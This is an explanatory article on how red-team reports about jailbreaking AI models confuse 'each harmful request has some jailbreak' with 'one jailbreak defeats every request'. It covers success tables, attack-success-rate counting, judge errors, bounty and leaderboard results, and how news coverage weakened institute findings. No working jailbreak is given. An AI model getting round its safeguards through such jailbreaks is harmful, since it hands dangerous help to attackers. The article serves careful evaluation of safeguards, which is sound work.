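# Quantifier scope in red-team reports: "every harmful request has a jailbreak" and "one jailbreak defeats every request"

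## What do the two claims say?

Developers try to keep AI models from helping with certain things, such as building weapons, and testers try to get that help anyway. Testers' reports can contain two claims that are easy to confuse. The per-request claim is that for every harmful request there is at least one jailbreak that defeats the model's safeguards, though each request may need a different jailbreak. The single-jailbreak claim is that there is one jailbreak that defeats the safeguards on every harmful request. The claims differ in whether "every" or "one" comes first, which logicians call a difference in quantifier scope.

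### Red-teaming, safeguards and jailbreaks

Red-teaming is an organised search for a system's weaknesses by people who play the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it in a glossary of attacks on machine learning as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, says that red teams testing AI models often look for inputs that will make the model behave badly.

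Safeguards are measures meant to stop a harmful request from getting a harmful answer. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, and may also add separate filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built from additional language models. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it midway.

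A harmful request is a question or task that the safeguards should block. Any claim about "every harmful request" depends on which requests count as harmful, and this is not always obvious. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found some that don't violate the providers' rules under any reasonable reading, including a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly permissible.

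NIST and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both define jailbreaking by its aim, which is to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce. By that definition, a failed attempt is still a jailbreak. The per-request and single-jailbreak claims are about success, so for them a jailbreak is an input, or a way of producing inputs, that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Including ways of producing inputs allows one jailbreak to apply to many requests. Chouldechova and colleagues define an attack mathematically as a transformation that takes a harmful prompt and returns an altered one. The same transformation may work on some requests and fail on others.

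### "Every", "some" and scope

"Every" and "some" are quantifiers, words that specify how many things a statement covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014) calls them "marks of generality", a family that also includes "most", "many" and "few". In logic, "some" means "at least one", so it also covers cases where there are two or fifty.

When a sentence has two quantifiers, their order affects its meaning. Lee's *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy* gives the example of classes at a university. "Every class has a teacher" is true of any university that is running normally, but "One teacher takes every class" could be true only of a very small one.

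You would check the two claims differently. To check that every class has a teacher, you look for a name beside each class on the timetable, and the names can differ. To check that one teacher takes every class, you pick a name and look for it beside every class. If it is missing from any of them, you pick another name and start again.

The scope of a quantifier is the part of the sentence it governs, and the quantifier with the wider scope is read first. In "every class has a teacher", "every class" governs "a teacher", so the teacher may vary with the class. In "one teacher takes every class", "one teacher" governs "every class", so the same teacher takes all the classes.

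Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one". Let x stand for a harmful request, j for a jailbreak, and D(j, x) for "j defeats the safeguards on x". The two claims are then:

- Per-request claim: ∀x ∃j D(j, x)
- Single-jailbreak claim: ∃j ∀x D(j, x)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the scope of a quantifier as the formula that comes directly after it. In the per-request claim, ∃j lies inside the scope of ∀x, so the choice of jailbreak can depend on the request. The single-jailbreak claim puts ∀x inside the scope of ∃j, so the jailbreak is chosen before any request is considered.

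Neither formula is true or false until someone specifies the domain, the set of things x and j range over. Removing requests from the domain or adding jailbreaks to it makes both claims easier to satisfy.

### Reading the claims off a table

To illustrate the two formulas, suppose a red team tries three jailbreaks on each of three harmful requests and records the outcomes in a success table, with requests as rows and jailbreaks as columns.

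| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B | Jailbreak C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | success | refused | refused |
| Request 2 | refused | success | refused |
| Request 3 | refused | refused | success |

The per-request claim is true if every row has at least one success, in any column, and every row here has one. The single-jailbreak claim is true if at least one column has a success in every row. No column here does, since each jailbreak worked once and failed twice. So for these requests and jailbreaks the per-request claim is true and the single-jailbreak claim is false, which proves that the per-request claim does not imply the other.

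A much weaker claim is that some jailbreak works on some request: ∃x ∃j D(j, x). One success anywhere in the table makes it true, even if the other eight squares are refusals. "The model can be jailbroken" need mean no more than this, and much red-teaming aims only to show this much. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", finding valuable examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common they are. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that one successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but does not show how consistently the attack works across requests.

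The weak claim can sound strong when "every" appears elsewhere in the sentence. For example, Davies (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, demonstrated that every frontier model remains vulnerable to jailbreaking, and the summary of the talk in *State of Jailbreaks* gives a success rate of 100% across all systems. Here "every" ranges over models and the 100% is a share of systems, so the sentence would be true as worded even if each model had been jailbroken on only one request. The requests also differed in difficulty, with biological misuse taking five hours to unlock and other harmful content ten minutes.

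In a real test, the weak claim can be true while the single-jailbreak claim fails. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model behind an early version of Anthropic's filters, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. They extracted some harmful information, but no submission answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unrestricted model. When the team required detail similar to that model's, nobody got past six.

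The per-request claim is harder to judge from those figures. If one participant answered questions one to six and another answered only seven to ten, each question would have been answered by at least one participant, although neither answered more than six. If everyone got stuck on the same four questions, the per-request claim would fail as well. The highest score in any one column cannot distinguish these cases, so one has to check each row to see whether anyone answered that question.

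### What an attack success rate leaves open

Most reports condense the table into one number, the attack success rate (ASR). This is the share of attempts or requests on which a jailbreak succeeds, under a stated rule for what counts as success. The simplest version divides successful attempts by all attempts. The invented table has three successes in nine squares, so its ASR is 33%. Each jailbreak alone also has an ASR of 33%, because it succeeds on one request out of three.

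None of the requests in this table is safe, although the 33% figure might suggest that two thirds of them are. Each request has a jailbreak, and an attacker who could try all three jailbreaks would get every answer.

Other arrangements of the three successes also give an ASR of 33%. If all three are in column A, one jailbreak defeats every request, so the single-jailbreak claim is true. If all three are in the first row, both claims are false, because no jailbreak works on the second or third request. The overall rate can't show whether either claim is true, because it counts successes without recording which jailbreak worked on which request.

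Some testers count differently. They mark a request as defeated if any attempt on it worked, and report the share of requests defeated. By that rule the table with one success in each row scores 100%. Nguyen and colleagues write the rule as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[∃t ≤ K : J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1]

Here n is the number of requests, qᵢ is one of them, yᵢₜ is the model's response to it on attempt t, and K is the largest number of attempts allowed. J is the judge, a person or program that returns 1 for a success. The bracket contributes 1 if some attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. This puts an ∃ inside the sum, so a score of 100% means that for every request some attempt worked. If the attempts use different jailbreaks, that is exactly the per-request claim for the requests on the list, and it does not support the single-jailbreak claim.

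The choice of rule can change the figure a lot. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31% on the same model. The experimenters had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the first method, but had taken a single response for the rival. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the gap may be due more to the counting than to the methods. The choice of judge also matters. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack on 50 requests and three models. It succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 2.7% when a stricter judge checked whether the response was specific and convincing.

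*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a full-scale success table. It tests eight openly downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm, and reports results for eleven jailbreaks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% when the testers sent the requests plainly to 18.65% when they used jailbreaks, so some supposedly blocked requests need no jailbreak. Maple and colleagues point out that one can calculate an ASR for each attack or for each request, among other groupings. In a success table, the rate for an attack is a column average and the rate for a request is a row average. The single-jailbreak claim requires a column average of 100%, while the per-request claim requires only that no row average is zero.

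The published figures do not go down to that level. Maple and colleagues withhold the detailed results, partly to avoid helping attackers, and report averages across all eight models for each category of attack. The highest average, 35.7%, does not rule out a jailbreak that defeated every request on one model. Even the full table would not settle the per-request claim cleanly. The automatic judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe when the team checked it against human labels, and a single false success is enough to make a row count as defeated.

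A red-team report may say that a model "can be jailbroken", or that an attack succeeded 33% of the time. A reader can't tell from either statement whether at least one request has a jailbreak, every request has some jailbreak that works on it, or a single jailbreak works on every request. These findings have different consequences for what an attacker can do and what the developer should fix. It helps to know which of them the testers have evidence for before drawing any conclusion about how safe the model is.

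## Which claim follows from the other?

The single-jailbreak claim implies the per-request claim. If one jailbreak defeats the safeguards on every harmful request, then every harmful request has a jailbreak, namely that one. The reverse implication needs an assumption about how the jailbreaks relate to each other, which may be false for a real model.

### From one jailbreak to every request

Suppose one jailbreak, u, defeats the safeguards on every harmful request. Then u works on any particular harmful request, so that request has at least one jailbreak. This holds whichever request we choose, so every harmful request has a jailbreak.

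The formal proof in Fallacy Files' *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy*, part of an online guide to errors in reasoning, has the same structure. With D(j, x) as before, the steps are:

1. Assume ∃j ∀x D(j, x), and let u be a jailbreak for which ∀x D(u, x).
2. Let z be any request. By step 1, D(u, z).
3. So some jailbreak defeats the safeguards on z: ∃j D(j, z).
4. Since z could have been any request, ∀x ∃j D(j, x).

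If one jailbreak defeats only a certain share of requests, it still follows that at least that share has a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, such as explosives or cyberattacks. The study used 72 requests per domain, so a jailbreak that just meets the threshold defeats 54 of them. At least 54 requests therefore have a jailbreak, and the other 18 may have none.

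### From every request to one jailbreak

The reverse inference is invalid. In the invented table of three requests and three jailbreaks, every request had a jailbreak, but no single jailbreak defeated all three requests.

The proof doesn't work in reverse. The per-request claim guarantees that request 1 has a jailbreak and that request 2 has one, but not that the same jailbreak works on both.

Logicians call this mistake the quantifier-shift fallacy. It infers that one thing works for every case from the fact that each case has something that works. The mistake is easy to spot when the conclusion is absurd, as in the Fallacy Files example that everyone has a mother, so some woman is the mother of everyone. It is harder to notice in a red-team report because a jailbreak that works on every request is not absurd. The valid and invalid inferences also look much alike, since they differ only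 in direction.

Some philosophers, including Harry Gensler in a logic textbook, have accused Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke of this fallacy. Edward Feser quotes Gensler and rejects all three accusations, though a little less firmly in Locke's case. The accusation against Aquinas concerns the "Third Way", an argument for the existence of God. Aquinas seems to reason that each perishable thing fails to exist at some time, so if everything were perishable, there would have been a time when nothing existed. That doesn't follow, because perishable things can exist at overlapping times, just as a family can continue indefinitely even though each member is absent at some time.

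Brian Davies, in *Aquinas's Third Way* (2001), replies that this was not Aquinas's argument. On Davies's reading, Aquinas argued that anything generated depends on something else for its existence, so not everything can be generated. Davies adds that Aquinas accepted the counterexample to the supposed argument, that an endless series of things could overlap and leave no empty moment. Magee (2017), in *The Alleged Birthday Fallacy in Aquinas's Third Way*, points out that the supposed argument would commit Aquinas to proving that material things had a beginning in time, which Aquinas thought philosophy could not do. John (2012), in *Aquinas and quantifier mistakes*, instead looks for an unstated premise that would make the step valid. These defences concern what Aquinas meant or left out, and none of them makes the inference valid without an added premise.

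Mathematicians have separate names for the two orders. A function is continuous if, for every point and every tolerance, there is some distance such that moving less than that distance from the point changes the function's value by less than the tolerance. It is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, one distance works at all points. The function x² is continuous on the whole number line but not uniformly continuous, because it gets steeper as x grows and the distance that works for a given tolerance shrinks toward zero.

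Between 0 and 10, one distance does work for every point. For any x and y in that range, |x² − y²| = |x + y| · |x − y| ≤ 20|x − y|, so if x and y are less than ε/20 apart, their squares are less than ε apart. "One distance works for all" is true here because the curve's steepness is limited in that range, not because it follows logically from "each point has a distance."

### Denying the two claims

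Developers often report what testers failed to find, so it helps to work out what the denials of the two claims mean. To deny a statement that begins with quantifiers, change each "every" to "some" and each "some" to "every", keep the order, and deny what comes after them. This gives:

- No jailbreak is universal: ∀j ∃x ¬D(j, x). Each jailbreak fails on at least one request.
- Some request withstands every jailbreak: ∃x ∀j ¬D(j, x). There is a request on which they all fail.

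The single-jailbreak claim is false when no jailbreak is universal, meaning that every column of a success table contains a refusal. The per-request claim is false when some request withstands every jailbreak, meaning that at least one row contains only refusals. Such a row puts a refusal in every column, so if the per-request claim is false, the single-jailbreak claim is false too.

The reverse inference fails on the same three-by-three table, where every column has two refusals but every row has a success. A developer who concludes from "no jailbreak is universal" that some requests are safe from all jailbreaks commits the defender's version of the quantifier-shift fallacy.

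Anthropic avoided this mistake in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5 over a suspected jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of the model's cyber capabilities, but that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. The second claim still differs from "every harmful request has a jailbreak" because its "every" ranges over safeguards, not requests.

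FAR.AI's wording is looser. Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two other models. They found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and conclude that both were "robust to all jailbreaks tested". The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the phrase "held against every attack we ran". Read literally, both phrases mean that no jailbreak worked on any request, which is a much stronger claim than that no universal jailbreak was found.

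A jailbreak that defeated 70% of a domain would not have counted as universal. The testers also first tried each jailbreak on only eight requests per domain, and dropped it from that domain unless it succeeded on at least four. If eight jailbreaks had each defeated a different one of those requests, the testers would have dropped all eight, even though together they defeated every request. There is no sign that this happened, but the absence of a universal jailbreak does not rule it out.

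In a separate check without any jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 360 harmful requests at least once in ten tries. This could be a grading error, since the automatic graders wrongly marked 2.3% of unsuccessful responses as successful when the team compared the graders' labels with human labels. The announcement warns that the result is not a certificate of safety.

### The claims in order of strength

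The strongest claim a developer could make is full robustness, meaning that no jailbreak works on any request (∀x ∀j ¬D(j, x)). If there is at least one request, full robustness implies that some request withstands every jailbreak, and therefore that no jailbreak is universal.

The attacker's single-jailbreak claim likewise implies the per-request claim, which implies that some jailbreak works on some request. Each of these three claims negates one of the developer's statements, so only four situations are possible.

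| Situation | Single-jailbreak claim | Per-request claim | Some jailbreak works on some request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak defeats every request | true | true | true |
| Every request has a jailbreak, but none is universal | false | true | true |
| Some requests have a jailbreak, others withstand them all | false | false | true |
| Full robustness | false | false | false |

Even if we know that no single jailbreak defeats every request and that at least one jailbreak defeats some request, we still can't tell whether every request has a jailbreak.

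Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted its order, that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. It also repeated that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If full robustness is impossible and no universal jailbreak exists, Fable 5 belongs in one of the two middle rows, but neither statement shows which.

Even the bottom row depends on which requests count as harmful. Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets answers only to these requests, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but never to the core harmful ones. It classed the technique that prompted the government's order as minor. Amazon researchers had used the technique to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing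 how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. If such requests count as harmful, the technique rules out full robustness. Otherwise, it doesn't establish even the weakest of the attacker's claims.

### When the reverse inference works

An extra premise can make the shift from "each" to "one" valid. The simplest is that only one jailbreak was used. Davies gives an example from a colleague, Gyula Klima: "every road leads to a place" does not imply that there is a place to which every road leads, but it does if Rome is the only place being considered. Similarly, if testers used a single jailbreak and every request was defeated by a jailbreak they used, that one defeated them all. This requires counting jailbreaks correctly, and it is easy to mistake a search procedure that tries thousands of inputs for one jailbreak.

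The shift also works if the list of requests is finite and the sets of defeated requests are nested, meaning that for any two jailbreaks, one defeats everything the other does. Suppose each request has a jailbreak, and let b be a jailbreak that defeats as many requests as any other. If b missed a request, some jailbreak k would defeat it. Since b would not defeat everything k does, k would have to defeat everything b does, plus the request b missed. But then k would defeat more requests than b, which contradicts the choice of b. So b defeats every request.

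One repair of Aquinas's argument in Fallacy Files assumes that there are finitely many things, that nothing returns after it ceases to exist, and that nothing new appears. The set of things that have ceased to exist can then only grow, so the sets for different times are nested. If each thing ceases to exist at some time, there will eventually be a time when nothing is left.

The list has to be finite because an infinite one may have no largest set, just as there is no largest integer. Suppose requests and jailbreaks are both numbered without end, and each jailbreak defeats exactly the requests with lower numbers than its own. The sets are nested and every request has a jailbreak, but no jailbreak defeats them all. Testers' lists are always finite, so this problem arises only for claims about an unlimited range of requests.

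A more general condition is that any two jailbreaks can be merged: for any two, there is a jailbreak that defeats every request that either of them defeats. Number the requests x₁ to xₙ, and for each request xᵢ choose a jailbreak jᵢ that defeats it. Then add the jailbreaks one at a time:

1. Start with j₁, which defeats x₁.
2. Merge it with j₂. The result defeats x₁ and x₂.
3. Merge that result with j₃. The new result defeats x₁, x₂ and x₃.
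4. Continue until you have added jₙ. The final jailbreak defeats every request.

In the three-by-three table, merging A and B would give a jailbreak that works on requests 1 and 2, and merging that with C would give one that works on all three. Nested jailbreaks are a special case, because the stronger of any two already works on every request that either one works on.

Assuming that any two jailbreaks can be merged is a strong assumption. If a universal jailbreak exists, it defeats every request that either of the two defeats, so every pair can be merged. The steps above prove the converse for a finite list on which every request has a jailbreak. For such a list, then, any two jailbreaks can be merged if and only if a universal jailbreak exists. Anyone who relies on merging needs evidence for it, and the per-request claim provides none.

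The evidence has to come from experiments, because the result depends on how a particular model responds. An attacker can combine two jailbreaks, but the combination is a new column in the table, and someone has to test it on each request. Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks by combining 67 basic techniques, and they report that combining techniques often makes a jailbreak more effective. But when they compared jailbreaks with and without each technique, some techniques made almost no difference or lowered the success rate, and others had mixed effects across models and domains.

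A higher average success rate would not prove that two jailbreaks had merged, either. Suppose one jailbreak defeats requests 1 and 2, another defeats request 3, and their combination defeats requests 2, 3 and 4. The combination has the highest success rate of the three, but it fails on request 1. The proof requires each merged jailbreak to defeat every request that either of its parts defeated, and a list of 72 requests could take 71 merges.

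Attackers can still benefit from using several jailbreaks separately when they don't merge into one. Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks partly accounts for this. It scores breadth by how many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the same technique works on, but assessors may raise the final grade if a jailbreak links with other known ones and the combined risk is materially worse.

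## Which everyday phrasings hide the difference?

Some everyday sentences can express either the per-request claim or the single-jailbreak claim. "A jailbreak works on every request" can mean that one jailbreak works on all of them, or that each request has some jailbreak that works on it. "Every request is defeated by a jailbreak" has the same two meanings. Linguists call this scope ambiguity, because either quantifier can take the wider scope.

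The surface-scope reading keeps the quantifiers in their written order, and the inverse-scope reading reverses them. For "a jailbreak works on every request", surface scope gives the single-jailbreak claim and inverse scope gives the per-request claim. For "every request is defeated by a jailbreak", surface scope gives the per-request claim and inverse scope gives the single-jailbreak claim.

### Which reading do people choose?

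People tend to interpret quantifiers in word order, but how strongly depends on the sentence. In *Interpretation of Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, Kurtzman and MacDonald (1988) showed 24 students sentences such as "Every kid climbed a tree", followed by either "The trees were full of apples" or "The tree was full of apples". The students judged whether the two sentences were compatible. Other pairs began with sentences like "A kid climbed every tree" and continued with "the kid" or "the kids". The table gives the share of follow-up sentences that students accepted.

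| Type of first sentence | Follow-up about one | Follow-up about several |
|---|---|---|
| Every kid climbed a tree (action) | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Every kid saw a tree (perception) | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| A kid climbed every tree (action) | 87.5% | 14.5% |
| A kid saw every tree (perception) | 85.4% | 14.5% |

The preference was strongest when "a" came first, as in "a jailbreak works on every request". When "every" came first, the verb mattered a lot. Several children can easily see the same tree, but it is a little odd for them all to climb it, and Kurtzman and MacDonald think this explains the difference. An attacker can use one jailbreak many times, so people may read "every request is defeated by a jailbreak" more like the sentences about seeing. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't test sentences about jailbreaks.

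"Every kid climbed a tree" is also true if all the kids climbed the same tree, so students who took the surface reading had no logical reason to reject a follow-up about one tree. Kurtzman and MacDonald acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that when a reading allows either one thing or several, people tend to imagine several.

Bruening (2019), in *Experiments Reveal that Scope is Not Frozen in English Double Object Constructions*, tested sentences closer to the two about jailbreaks, including passives. In one experiment, 76 people answered questions such as how many visitors there were if "there were five drinks and a visitor poured every drink". Given a choice of one or five, 30.3% chose five. With "every drink was poured by a visitor", 75.0% chose five. If people read sentences about jailbreaks the same way, about 70% would take "a jailbreak defeated every request" to mean that a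 single jailbreak defeated them all, and about 25% would read "every request was defeated by a jailbreak" that way.

Word order doesn't always determine which reading people choose. In the same experiment, 97.4% of people inferred that there were five drinks from "a drink was poured by every visitor", although "a drink" comes first. They probably chose the more plausible reading, since five people rarely pour one drink together.

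People can also see a reading without preferring it. In Bruening's other experiment, 69 people judged whether sentences could be true of a picture. When the picture showed different girls catching different rabbits, 72.5% accepted "A girl caught every rabbit". Bruening also describes Anderson (2004), in which people chose the inverse reading of such sentences 19% of the time when they saw the sentence alone, but 96% of the time when the context supported it. The headline of a red-team report usually can't provide that context, though the full report can.

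Some readers may never settle on a meaning. Dwivedi (2013), in *Interpreting Quantifier Scope Ambiguity*, measured reading times and concluded that people process these sentences superficially and work out the scope only when a task requires it. Earlier tests had also shown that readers' preferred interpretations differ widely between sentences with the same grammar. Readers almost always preferred to interpret "Every kid climbed a tree" as involving several trees, but they preferred several diamonds for "Every jeweller appraised a diamond" only about half the time.

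If testers have shown only that each request has some jailbreak, "a jailbreak works on every request" will mislead most readers, who will take it to mean that a single jailbreak works on all of them. That claim is stronger and may be false. "Every request is defeated by a jailbreak" is safer, because its surface reading is true whether the jailbreaks differ or not. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) describes the same asymmetry: the inverse reading of an "every … a" sentence is a special case of its surface reading, but this is not so when "a" comes first.

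### Five phrases that need rewriting

"Any" can mean "every" or "at least one". The University of Washington's *Translation Gotchas*, a course reading on turning English into logic, gives the example of a student who will get an A by solving "any problem on the final". One correct answer may be enough if the student did well on the midterm, but otherwise the student may need to solve every problem. Similarly, "the safeguards have failed if an attacker can jailbreak any request" could mean that the attacker needs to be able to jailbreak only one request, or all of them.

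The ambiguity is worse in a negative sentence. "No jailbreak works on any request" most naturally means that every jailbreak fails on every request, which is full robustness. But a writer who uses "any request" to mean "whatever request you choose" may mean only that no single jailbreak works on every request. The two readings are the strongest and weakest of the developer's claims from the previous section.

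Bare plurals are plural nouns without a quantifier such as "some" or "all", like "jailbreaks" in "Jailbreaks defeat all safeguards". That sentence could mean that each safeguard has a jailbreak that defeats it, or that several jailbreaks each defeat every safeguard. It could also be a loose generalisation about what jailbreaks usually do. "These keys open all the doors" is similarly ambiguous, because there could be one key for each door or several copies of a master key.

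Passive phrasing can leave out the jailbreak. In "Every request can be jailbroken", readers can't tell whether the same jailbreak works each time. The sentence is true even if each request needs a different one, so it supports only the per-request claim, though a reader may imagine a single jailbreak that works on them all. "Can" also leaves unclear whether the testers tried every request or are generalising from the ones they tried.

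"Universal" is unclear unless the report says what the jailbreak is universal across, which could be the requests in one category, all categories, or different models. Anthropic's June statement about Fable 5 used the word only for one model's cyber capabilities. Someone who has just read about a jailbreak that transfers between models could easily think it meant "across models" there too. Testers also disagree about how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal.

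A success rate is ambiguous unless the testers say what they counted. A rate of 80% could mean that 80% of attempts worked, that one jailbreak defeated 80% of the requests, or that 80% of the requests were each defeated by some jailbreak, not necessarily the same one.

The table gives two plain versions of each phrase, using an invented test with 50 requests where a number helps.

| Phrase | One meaning, stated plainly | Another meaning, stated plainly |
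|---|---|---|
| "No jailbreak works on any request" | Every jailbreak we tried failed on every request | Every jailbreak we tried failed on at least one request |
| "Jailbreaks defeat all safeguards" | For each safeguard, we found at least one jailbreak that defeats it | Jailbreaks A and B each defeat every safeguard we tested |
| "Every request can be jailbroken" | For each of the 50 requests, at least one jailbreak worked, though not always the same one | Jailbreak A worked on all 50 requests |
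| "We found a universal jailbreak" | Jailbreak A worked on all 50 biology requests on model M | Jailbreak A worked on all 50 biology requests on every model we tested |
| "The success rate was 80%" | For 40 of the 50 requests, at least one jailbreak worked | Jailbreak A worked on 40 of the 50 requests |

Naming the jailbreak, as in "jailbreak A", is the safest fix, but "the same jailbreak" also works well. Kurtzman and MacDonald tested sentences such as "Every kid climbed the same tree" and "Every kid climbed a different tree", and found no reliable effect of word order on how students interpreted them. "A different jailbreak" is slightly too strong for the claim that every request has a jailbreak, because two requests may share one. "A possibly different jailbreak" is accurate.

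Replacing "every" with "each" helps less, because it only makes one reading more likely. *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces To Temporal Databases* gives the example "a guard inspected every gate" and notes that "each gate" would make a reading with different guards more likely.

Mathematicians avoid this ambiguity by always interpreting quantifiers in the order in which they appear, a convention taught in the University of Washington reading. Testers could adopt it in a technical appendix, but it won't keep people from misreading a press release, because most readers have never heard of it.

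### Adding a quantifier over models

Many reports cover several models, which adds a third quantifier. Let m stand for a model and D(j, x, m) for "jailbreak j defeats the safeguards on request x in model m". Five statements are especially easy to confuse:

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| One jailbreak works on every request in every model | ∃j ∀m ∀x D(j, x, m) |
| Each model has its own universal jailbreak | ∀m ∃j ∀x D(j, x, m) |
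| Each request has a jailbreak that works on it in every model | ∀x ∃j ∀m D(j, x, m) |
| In each model, each request has some jailbreak | ∀m ∀x ∃j D(j, x, m) |
| Each model fails on at least one request | ∀m ∃x ∃j D(j, x, m) |

If there is at least one request and one model, the top statement implies all the others, and each of the others implies the bottom one. But "each model has its own universal jailbreak" and "each request has a jailbreak that works on it in every model" don't imply each other.

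Suppose there are two models, two requests and only two jailbreaks, A and B. If A works on both requests but only in model 1, and B works on both requests but only in model 2, then each model has its own universal jailbreak, but neither request has a jailbreak that works in both models. If instead A works only on request 1 and B works only on request 2, but both work in both models, then each request has a jailbreak that works in every model, but neither model has a universal jailbreak.

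### The AI Security Institute's "every system"

A heading in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, makes a three-quantifier claim: "We've found universal jailbreaks for every system we've tested." The text below it defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests "for a given model". So the claim is that each system has its own universal jailbreak, which works on a range of requests but not necessarily every request. Someone skimming the headings could conclude instead that the institute has one jailbreak that works on all AI systems.

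This is still a strong claim about each system. The institute adds that the jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information, and that the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute's comparison of two systems also suggests that the jailbreaks were separate. The systems came out six months apart, and the testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. They needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. If the public weakness had worked equally well on the later system, the testers would have had little reason to spend seven hours finding another way in.

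Other accounts of the finding changed the wording. The AI Security Institute summarised it in a blog post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and ministers promoted it in a UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. UKTN then covered it in *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds*, and Computer Weekly in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

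| Where | Wording | What it keeps or loses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, safeguards chapter | "universal jailbreaks for every system we've tested" | Keeps the full claim, with a definition that limits each jailbreak to one model |
| AI Security Institute, executive summary | "vulnerabilities in every system we've tested" | Loses "universal"; one successful request per system would make it true |
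| AI Security Institute, blog post | universal jailbreaks "in every system we tested" | Keeps "universal", but defines it by categories of request and omits "for a given model" |
| UK government | every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass" | Loses "universal" here; a later sentence explains the term but doesn't connect it to every system |
| UKTN | "security flaws across all systems tested" | Loses "universal"; also leaves open whether the systems share the same flaws |
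| Computer Weekly | every system "vulnerable to some sort of bypass" | Loses "universal" here; uses the term later without defining it |

All six versions keep "every system", but four drop the claim that one jailbreak covers many requests. Someone who reads only the press release learns that each system has some weakness. This is the bottom statement in the table of formulas, and it is much weaker than what the institute found.

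The explanations of "universal jailbreak" also became weaker. The press release calls it "a general way of getting round a model's safety rules", which keeps the generality and the limit to one model. UKTN repeats this almost word for word but leaves out "general". Under UKTN's definition, even a jailbreak that worked on only one request would be universal.

The blog post's definition, by contrast, requires a jailbreak to work across "a range of harmful request categories", while the report requires only a range of requests. A jailbreak that worked only on biology questions, but on many of them, would meet the report's definition but not the blog post's. This matters because the comparison of ten minutes with seven hours involved only biological misuse.

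Later accounts also made that comparison sound broader than it was. The institute found the 40-fold increase in time by comparing two systems, but the press release describes an increase "between model generations", and Computer Weekly describes one "across multiple model generations". These phrases suggest a trend among models in general, whereas the report warns that progress is uneven and that some recent systems are still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

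### "No model is fully resistant"

A single jailbreak that defeats every request on every model would justify saying "one technique works on every model and in every category we tested". The technique comes first in that sentence, so it must stay the same throughout. But "works in a category" may mean only that the technique defeats some request in that category. Suppose there are 15 models and ten categories of 50 requests each. A technique that defeats just one request per category on each model has worked in every category on every model, but has succeeded in only 150 of 7,500 attempts, or 2%. A single-jailbreak claim across models requires the technique to work on every request on every model. Testers who adapt it each time would also need to explain why it still counts as one jailbreak.

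"No model is fully resistant" is a far weaker claim. It means that every model fails at least once, possibly on different requests and with different jailbreaks. In July 2026, The Next Web's headline *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* continued with "Attack success rates hit 88%." Most readers would probably conclude that 88% of attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded on some model.

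The article, based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Cisco researchers getting information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It then gives success rates of 8% to 88% for 15 models from five companies. Those figures match a Cisco study from May, which tested 15 models from the same companies on many kinds of content.

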